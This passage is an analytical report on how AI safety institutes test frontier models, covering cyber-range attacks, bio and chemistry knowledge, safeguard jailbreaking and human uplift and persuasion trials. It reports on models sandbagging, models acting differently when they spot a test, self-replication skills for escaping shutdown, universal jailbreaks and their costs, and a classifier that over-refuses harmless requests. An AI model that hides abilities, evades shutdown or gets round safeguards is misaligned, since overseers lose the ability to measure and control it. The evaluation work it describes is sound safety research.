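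A well-run company's network would be harder to attack than The Last Ones. According to UK AISI, its ranges have no active defenders and lack defensive software that companies often use. Models also aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks on its own once it has access to them, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

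*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested an attacking AI agent on a simulated business network with and without a defending AI agent. Without a defender, the attacker took over the network in 4 hours and 11 minutes and compromised 11 of 13 machines. With a defender, the attacker still won both runs. One took just over 12 hours and compromised 6 machines, while the other took 4 hours and 45 minutes and compromised 11. An active defender may therefore slow an attack a great deal or hardly at all, and two runs are too few to say which is more common. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders, and UK AISI is building such tests.

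### What ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 per cent to about 65 per cent. If the true rate were at the lower limit, the chance of three or more successes would be 2.5 per cent. The chance of three or fewer would be the same if the true rate were at the upper limit.

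| Model | Range | Attempts completed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The later version of Mythos Preview may well be better than the first at The Last Ones, but the completion counts are only weak evidence of this. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among their twenty attempts, a gap of three or more successes would still appear about 37 per cent of the time. The institute would need about 40 attempts with each version, or up to four billion tokens per version, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent. The number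 of steps completed is a better basis for comparison because it also counts progress made in failed attempts.

Three successes are enough to show that the attack is possible. Even if the true rate were only 7 per cent, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network the attempts might not be independent, because an early failure could alert the defenders.

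All these attempts used only two simulated networks. The intervals describe how often a model would succeed in repeated attacks on the same network, but another network might be much easier or harder. UK AISI usually calculates error bars from differences between tasks, which is impossible with a single network. The capture-the-flag suite covers many more tasks, but they are shorter and simpler. Officials therefore have much broader evidence about separate skills than about complete attacks.

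### Self-replication, chemistry and biology

For some threats, a full rehearsal would be dangerous or impractical, so UK AISI tests the component skills separately. One such threat is self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers where its operators cannot switch it off. The system would have to obtain its own weights and computing power, install a copy and keep it running. The institute's RepliBench tests include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

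AISI reports that on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time by summer 2025. The best scores that summer were 80 per cent for obtaining weights, 84 per cent for obtaining computing power, 46 per cent for installing a copy and 70 per cent for keeping it running.

A real attempt would require all four skills in sequence. If the best scores were the chances of passing each stage, and the stages were independent, an attempt would succeed about 22 per cent of the time (0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70). This figure only illustrates how the chance of failure grows over several stages, because the scores are averages over simplified tasks and may come from different models. A real system would also have to avoid detection, which could greatly reduce its chances. In 2025 the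 institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of any model trying to copy itself unprompted.

The institute has two private sets of open-ended questions, one in chemistry and one in biology. Each has more than 280 questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with doctorates or similar expertise scored 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology. The best models beat both scores in 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored roughly 61 per cent in biology.

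Other tests measure practical laboratory skills as well as knowledge. In one, the model writes a step-by-step plan for an experiment. The plan is scored out of ten, and a score below five means an essential part is missing. Models first produced workable plans in late 2024, and the institute had some of the plans tested in a laboratory to check the scoring. In another test, models give advice on an experiment that has gone wrong. The best models scored almost 90 per cent higher than the experts, who scored 44 per cent in biology. By mid-2025, models had also begun to beat experts at solving problems from photographs, for example of bacterial colonies in a dish.

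Models did worse when they had to put the parts of a task together. The institute asked them to design plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. The models could find the necessary DNA sequences in online databases, but they struggled to complete a design and sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order.

These biology results are from 2025, and the models of late 2026 are considerably stronger. The tests measure the quality of a model's advice, but only a trial with human participants can show whether a beginner could use that advice.

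### Why a failed test is weak evidence of safety

Finishing The Last Ones shows that a model can do it, but failing does not show that it can't, because the testers may not have brought out its full ability. The model may also have failed by chance, since one that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to 31 per cent.

A small token budget can cause testers to miss an ability more consistently than chance does. Testers limit budgets to keep tests affordable and comparable, and until recently this made little difference because many models soon stopped making progress. That changed for cyber tasks in late 2025. Working with Irregular, an AI security company, UK AISI found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

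UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the institute had stopped every attempt at 10 million, it would have reported that no model could take over the network. A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because models need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models in the institute's tests of shorter cyber tasks could succeed four times out of five on tasks that take people about 2 hours. With 50 million, they could do the same on tasks of about 14 hours.

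McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, also examined how the limit on the tokens a model can use affects its scores in other fields. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points to the average score on a set of hard mathematics problems. On a set of medical questions, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added almost nothing. More tokens seem to help most where a model can check its work, for example by running a program.

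The institute can get some idea of how much ability its test has missed by plotting success against the number of tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is only a minimum for what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and the later version of Mythos Preview at a high one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve. This also helps officials who worry about different attackers, because they can see how well a model does on the budget of a government agency or of a teenager with a stolen credit card. As tokens get cheaper, attackers will be able to buy more of them on the same budget.

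Even a flat curve shows only what a model can achieve with one scaffold and one set of tools. In its trends report, UK AISI warns that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot train them further, does not give them as much computing power as possible and does not always build a scaffold for the task. A determined attacker might take all three steps, especially with a model whose weights are public.

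### When a model underperforms on purpose

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could have learned to hide an ability because of a mistake in training, because a malicious developer wanted to deceive testers, or because it was pursuing a goal of its own. Giving the model more tokens would not help much, since it would still not use its full ability.

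UK AISI has confirmed that models can sandbag, or underperform on purpose, when instructed to. It also used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for unprompted sandbagging. It found no written reasoning about sandbagging, though a few models identified the situation as a test and behaved differently. The result is mildly reassuring, but the monitor could only find intentions that showed up in the transcripts.

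In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well researchers could detect sandbagging when they knew it might be present. A red team at UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five versions of an open-weight model. It trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers prove that the models still had the ability. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A blue team then had to identify which models were sandbagging.

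In the first round, the blue team had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three honest models. In the second round, it had another 80 hours and was allowed to train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Both scores were below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

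The training worked better than the score suggests. After learning from a single correct answer to a question from the test, every sandbagging model showed its full ability. Some honest models improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding something. But an institute that only wants to know how dangerous a model is can train every model this way and use the higher score, without determining whether the model was hiding something.

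There are reasons not to rely too much on training to reveal a model's hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues had only one blue team and one base model, and they suspect that a model hiding an ability for its own reasons could be harder to deal with than one trained to hide it until given a password. Training on questions from a different test did not work, so testers need a correct example of the task they are worried about. An example is easy to produce for a quiz but much harder for a 20-hour attack on a network. Testers also need permission to train the model, which UK AISI often does not have.

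### Decisions that capability tests can support

A pass on The Last Ones is enough to justify warning defenders. After the April test, UK AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep good logs. That advice is worth following whether the model's true success rate is 10 or 60 per cent, and whether the public version would help an attacker or refuse. Organisations that follow it also lose little if the institute has overestimated the danger.

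A pass can also be enough to trigger an if-then commitment. The commitment should specify the token budget and number of attempts, or the company could avoid reaching its threshold by allowing the model fewer tokens or attempts. A single verified success is a much easier threshold to apply than a success rate. If the threshold were a 50 per cent success rate on The Last Ones, ten attempts would be too few to show whether either version of Mythos Preview had reached it.

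The case for a restricted release also depends on the model's safeguards and its marginal risk. Capability tests can help measure the marginal risk if the institute gives other models the same tasks. In 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it was worse at cyber tasks than the leading closed American models. This finding supports the view that restricting an American model would keep some capabilities from attackers, at least for a while. Safeguards do little to reduce the risk from an open-weight model, so a capability test and a comparison with other models may be most of what a government needs to decide whether to oppose publication.

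Capability tests cannot forecast how much damage a release will cause. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected disaster from the scores alone. But the scores could still be accurate, because developers usually release models with filters that the institute turns off, and attackers may need time to learn to use a new tool. For the same reasons, a high score alone cannot justify withdrawing a model.

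Clearing a model as safe is the hardest decision to base on these tests. In 2024, UK AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks dangerous cyber abilities. A convincing argument should show that the model also fails much easier tasks, that more tokens and better scaffolds no longer improve its results, and that training it on correct examples does not reveal a hidden ability. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the version the institute tested. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower in April, but a later version of the model had completed it by May.

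## Tests of a model's safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The public got Claude Fable 5, with the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. A small group of trusted organisations got Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for cyber defence. A capability test with the safeguards switched off would give both versions the same score. An official would still have good reason to treat them differently, and would need a separate test of the safeguards to know how differently.

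FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, tested models from 2024 separately for chemistry knowledge and for compliance with dangerous requests. According to its article *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 per cent of a set of chemistry questions correctly. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might send. GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent.

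In the earlier worked example, releasing a dangerous model led to a loss of 100 and restricting it led to a loss of 15. Suppose everyone agrees that the model is dangerous without safeguards. If its safeguards prevent 90 per cent of the harm, the loss from release is 10 and the government should allow it. If they prevent only 80 per cent, the loss is 20 and restriction is better, even though the model's capability score is the same.

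A safeguard test also helps show whether a company has kept its if-then commitments. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes these as commitments to add safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold and could enable serious harm without them.

### How testers attack safeguards

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and usually add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests and answers. Some developers also search past conversations for signs of misuse and ban the users responsible.

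The simplest test sends the model a fixed list of harmful prompts and counts how many succeed. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes one in which Anthropic used 10,000 jailbreak prompts and reported that adding classifiers cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. But a real attacker can try again after a refusal. If each prompt had an independent 4.4 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 50 would have nearly a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic published a paper in November 2026 arguing that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real use.

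UK AISI tests safeguards by having experts attack them. The experts start with a set of requests that the company's policy forbids, in a field such as biological misuse, and look for a universal jailbreak. They also check whether the answers are about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, since a jailbreak that produces nonsense is of little use. The main result is the number of hours the experts needed to find the jailbreak.

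A narrow jailbreak gets past the safeguards for one kind of request. It is usually less serious than a universal one, because an attack tends to involve several steps and a narrow jailbreak may help with only one of them. Even a universal jailbreak does not prove that the model is dangerous. AISI cautions that a model may comply with a request but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice could not use.

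### Ten minutes and seven hours

By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, but some systems had become much harder to break. AISI compares two models released six months apart. For the first, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack, which worked on 98 per cent of the biological misuse requests. For the second, an expert needed more than seven hours to develop a new attack, which worked on 89 per cent. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

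This progress was uneven. For one model, experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but ten minutes for another kind of harmful request. Biological misuse may be easier to guard against because fewer people have legitimate reasons to ask such questions. The time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse also differed at least tenfold between two recent models from different companies. Some harmful requests succeeded without a jailbreak.

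More capable models did not reliably have better safeguards. Using attacks from a public competition, AISI found that models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well the models resisted those attacks. The institute thinks resistance depends mostly on how much a developer invests in defences. Officials therefore cannot assume that the newest model is the best protected.

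The time taken to find a jailbreak is also a rough measure, because it depends on who is searching and on luck. A jailbreak found in seven hours shows that seven hours can be enough, but another expert might have needed only two.

In a July 2026 test, FAR.AI measured effort in dollars instead. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

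FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks all failed, which is good evidence that the safeguards can withstand cheap attacks of the kinds it tried, but weaker evidence that they can withstand a skilled team that invents its own. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* limits the finding to "the scope of our testing", and UK AISI had already broken the safeguards on GPT-5.6 before the model launched.

### What the institutes found and developers repaired

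UK AISI published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, when the model was already generally available (Willison, 2026). The institute's experts had taken six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model used tools over many turns.

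OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the version OpenAI gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not check how well the final safeguards worked. The public therefore knows that the institute found a serious weakness and that OpenAI responded, but has no independent evidence that the response was enough.

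UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, the jailbreaks did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public hacking tests. OpenAI reproduced the attacks it had received and took measures against them, but UK AISI expected that more testing would reveal similar ones.

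That expectation matters more to an official than the number of repairs, because a developer can block one attack quickly and leave the underlying weakness in place. In Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, describes the aim as finding and fixing vulnerabilities before the systems are widely used. To check whether a company has done this, the institute needs time to attack the repaired version, and it should try new attacks as well as the old one.

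There is less public information from CAISI. In June 2026, Anthropic fixed a bypass of Fable 5's cyber safeguards that Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks that technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the fix and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could not publish its own assessment, so outsiders have only Anthropic's summary and cannot see how long CAISI's staff tried to break the safeguards or what they found.

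The repair also made the model less useful, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A developer could pass any safeguard test by having its model refuse everything, so institutes should also measure how many legitimate requests the model refuses, particularly from the defenders governments want to help.

### When a jailbreak should trigger action

A rule barring every model with a known jailbreak would have barred every system UK AISI had tested by the end of 2025. Fable 5 may have been an exception when it returned to the market, since nobody had yet reported a universal jailbreak for it, but Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant. Ignoring jailbreaks would be as unreasonable as such a rule, because some models can be jailbroken in a few minutes and others take days.

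A better trigger would specify how much effort the jailbreak took and whether the developer could fix it. For example, a government might ask for a delay if a team with a specified level of skill finds a universal jailbreak within 20 hours, the jailbroken model keeps most of its dangerous ability, and the repaired version fails another 20-hour test. The 20-hour figure is illustrative. As with any threshold, the government should set the number beforehand and make sure the testers get the full time.

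How many hours a jailbreak should take depends on the attacker. Seven hours would probably deter a curious teenager, but a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service can spend that long. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the work. But a company may notice the attempts and ban the attacker before one succeeds, so a test of a few hours done in cooperation with the developer may underestimate the difficulty of a real attack.

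### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic proposed four criteria for scoring how serious a jailbreak is.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It can significantly speed up even experts |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the same technique works on | A narrow target | Many targets or kinds of attack |
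| Ease of weaponization | How much human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily someone can obtain the technique | It takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

In a draft published soon afterwards, Anthropic turned the criteria into a scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The total score on the four criteria determines a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for instance, if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

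The scale measures how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw that month, before any other tool could find it, would have been severe. The same result today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

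This is a sensible way to measure marginal risk, but it makes one company's score depend on its rivals' safeguards. FAR.AI's results suggest that an attacker could try Grok 4.5 if Fable 5 refused. If Grok could do the same task, a jailbreak of Fable would add little risk. But two companies with equally weak safeguards could each cite the other's model to call their own jailbreaks harmless. An institute can avoid this by reporting how well each model's safeguards resisted attack separately from the severity of the jailbreak.

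The total can also hide important differences. A jailbreak that gives experts a powerful new ability but is very hard to find might score the same as a weaker one that anyone can look up. The first would mostly concern intelligence agencies, while the second might call for a warning to every small business. Officials should therefore ask for all four scores.

Anthropic was already working on the proposal with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners when it announced the plan. They were working together in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a very similar scale. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, according to the news list in the Forum's *Publications*.

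The Forum's version scores each criterion from zero to three. A jailbreak gets a three for capability gain if it makes the model about as useful for an attack as the same model without safeguards. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that the company had helped write the Forum's version. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale in the meantime.

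Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* objects that developers are writing the scale by which governments may judge them, although it agrees with Anthropic that the Fable jailbreak was minor. The jailbreak had contributed to the model's withdrawal, so Anthropic had a strong interest in a low severity score. Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tested could write the one piece of attack code that Fable had produced. If that is right, the capability gain from the jailbreak was close to zero. But Anthropic chose and ran the tests, and the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote on 26 June that the severity "remains contested".

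*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies publish, within six months, hazard levels and the safeguards required at each. Independent examiners would check that developers had those safeguards. This would remove developers' conflict of interest, but officials would still need developers' knowledge of how their systems fail.

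The criteria are reasonable, and who applies them probably matters more than who wrote them. An institute could use Anthropic's scale to reach its own score if it had the details of the jailbreak and could run the same task on other models. It would also need to hear about the jailbreak. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that most labs exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 lets researchers publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with the company, but it covers only cyber jailbreaks. The two severity scales also cover only cyber jailbreaks, so neither would help an official judge a jailbreak for biological weapons.

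### Why these tests cannot protect open-weight models

People who download a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals and run it without any classifiers, and the developer cannot force them to install a fix. In AISI's tests, experts needed 20 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model and five hours for a well-defended closed one. The 20-minute figure has limited relevance, because someone who has removed the safeguards does not need a jailbreak.

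Safeguard tests of open-weight models can still help a business that wants to run one responsibly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, an AI security company, found open-weight models generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. A hospital choosing a model should consider that finding, but an official worried about deliberate misuse should look at the capability tests instead.

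A developer could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing certain harmful material from the training data. AISI cites early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones. It is not yet clear how precisely this works or how well it would hold up in practice. Testers could check by trying to restore the missing skills with further training, but they would have to do so before the developer publishes the weights.

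Open-weight models also limit how long safeguards on closed models remain useful. As the cost of building a model with a given ability falls, more developers can build one, and some will publish it or protect it badly. Until that happens, strong safeguards on the leading models can delay widespread misuse. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare. An official who relies on safeguards to justify a release should therefore know roughly how long the delay will last and which defences need to be ready before it ends.

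## Trials with human participants

A model may write a sound laboratory plan that a beginner still cannot carry out. To find out how much a model helps, researchers have to give it to some people, withhold it from others and see how much better the first group does, a difference they call uplift.

The second group is essential because people can do a lot without AI. In a laboratory trial in Massachusetts in 2025, 69 per cent of the beginners who had AI models learned to grow human cells and keep them alive, but so did 55 per cent of those who had only the internet. The organisers also have to assign people to the groups at random. If participants could choose, the keenest might all pick the AI, and they would probably have done better anyway. The second group usually has internet access because a real attacker would have it, so the trial measures a kind of marginal risk.

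### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Massachusetts trial, the largest public one of its kind. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. One group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other 77 could use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, running without safety classifiers. Participants had no protocol and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who scored the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

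The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

This does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, it would have needed about 630 people, four times as many as it had, to have an 80 per cent chance.

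Less demanding measures favoured the AI group. It had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). The true effect could therefore be a slight hindrance or a considerable help, but a tenfold gain is very unlikely. This analysis deserves less weight than one planned in advance, because they added it only after seeing how few people had finished.

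Judging by the participants' chat logs, the gain may have been small partly because the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and beginners may not have been able to spot the errors. Four in ten people in the AI group also never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, presumably because a video can show how to handle the equipment. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so even the nine people who finished had not shown that they could make a virus on their own.

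Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial, and one of the two senior authors came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation helped pay for it. The Forum's members include companies whose models the participants used, and those companies would benefit from a finding of no uplift. However, the organisers had little room to skew the result, because they registered the main measure before the participants started work and wrote the analysis code before they knew who had been in which group.

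Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists no government AI institute among the trial's authors, funders or named partners, though it mentions guidance from experts in government. One adviser, Alex Anwyl-Irvine, has the same name as a contributor to UK AISI's trends report, but the paper doesn't give the adviser's affiliation.

### Why UK AISI's biology studies look more worrying

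UK AISI's own studies suggest more uplift. In one, AISI asked people without relevant expertise to write a plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

When a ratio of odds is above 1, it is larger than the corresponding ratio of probabilities. If 20 per cent of the internet group had written a workable plan, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54 per cent of the AI group had, which is 2.7 times the share. If 50 per cent of the internet group had, the AI group's figure would be 82 per cent, or about 1.6 times the share. AISI's 4.7 is therefore not directly comparable with the 1.4 from Massachusetts.

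The tasks also differed. AISI's participants had to produce a document, which a language model can largely write for them, while the participants in Massachusetts had to keep cells alive. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, on biology tasks done at a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. Someone making a biological weapon would have to succeed at both the planning and the laboratory work.

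AISI also reports from its own laboratory studies that novices with a model can succeed at hard tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between how much participants used a model and whether they managed to grow cells. Neither finding is strong evidence about whether using a model more helps, because participants chose how much to use it. Keen participants may ask more questions, but so may those who are struggling.

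AISI's trends report gives no success rates for these laboratory studies, and as of late November 2026 AISI's blog had no separate report on them. Ministers may have seen the figures, but without them outsiders cannot tell whether the novices did better than they would have with the internet alone.

### Cyber attacks

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a trial that UK AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of different skill levels attempted three simulated attacks, half with AI models and half without. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most estimates of uplift were not statistically significant.

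On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical skills. Novices gained most on the first questions, so the models may have mainly helped them get started. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this is weak evidence because the difference was not statistically significant and the figure leaves out everyone who gave up.

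Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of those needed at least three further messages to get round the refusal. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with at least some safeguards working, while the Massachusetts trial used models without classifiers. Officials need results with safeguards on to decide about hosted models and results with them off to decide about open weights.

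### Persuasion

Persuasion succeeds when a person changes their mind, so a computer cannot mark a test of it the way it marks a hacking task. UK AISI has therefore run very large experiments with human participants.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the first of these studies, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It covers three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people talked about politics with 19 models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27 per cent more so. Both had a larger effect than model size, so a rule based on computing power could miss a small model trained to persuade. Prompts to supply a lot of information were the most effective, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

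A second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments by researchers from UK AISI, Oxford and elsewhere, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed a British policy question by text with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

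The human persuaders included debaters from world championships, who could prepare in advance and win £1,000 bonuses. In the first two experiments, AI moved people about 14 points further than the control conversation did and 6 points further than the debaters did. In the third, it moved people 5.9 points further than 19 professional canvassers did. AI still outperformed the debaters after they were coached.

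AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It sent messages of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made AI write short messages at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the other side had lied.

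In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. The first version of the paper, in June, described AI as nearly three times as effective, and the November revision says more than three times. The ratio is rough because the canvassers' effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The estimated gap of 14.7 pence between AI and the canvassers is more precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

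These effects mostly wore off. In September 2026 the researchers again questioned 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on that group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

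The participants were also paid to take part, and talked to a stranger for about ten to fourteen minutes. A campaign would first have to get that much attention from voters. People may respond differently in person, to someone they know, or when more than £1 is at stake.

Governments can still use the results when they write election rules. For example, requiring labels on AI-written messages may do little to make them less persuasive, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labels did not have that effect. Voters might have a right to know that AI wrote a message anyway, but a government that wants to make such messages less persuasive would need another measure.

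### Results that arrive after the decision

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and had to decide by then whether the model needed extra safeguards. That summer, participants in Massachusetts used models from the same series with the safety classifiers off. Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, nine months after the release, when Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6. Even if the results had come in time, they would not have settled the question, because the interval around the estimated effect still allowed for considerable uplift.

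The cyber trial became outdated even faster. RAND published it on 28 May 2026, the month after UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated network by itself, but the trial's participants had used weaker models. A novice may need much less skill if the model can carry out the attack, so the trial is a poor guide to what novices could do with the models of mid-2026.

A laboratory trial is hard to fit into the period before a launch. The sessions in Massachusetts took eight weeks, not counting recruitment, ethics approval and analysis, and an institute may have a new model for only three weeks. Online experiments are quicker. Hackenburg and colleagues finished collecting data for their main experiments on 13 May 2026 and published a month later. An institute could perhaps run one short online experiment before a launch if it had the participants and software ready.

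Even a fast trial would need a different design to inform a release decision. In the Massachusetts trial, the AI group could switch between models from three companies and the control group had no AI, so the trial measured the effect of having AI in general. To measure the marginal risk of one new model, researchers should give the control group the best existing model. The difference between the groups would probably be smaller, so the trial would need even more people.

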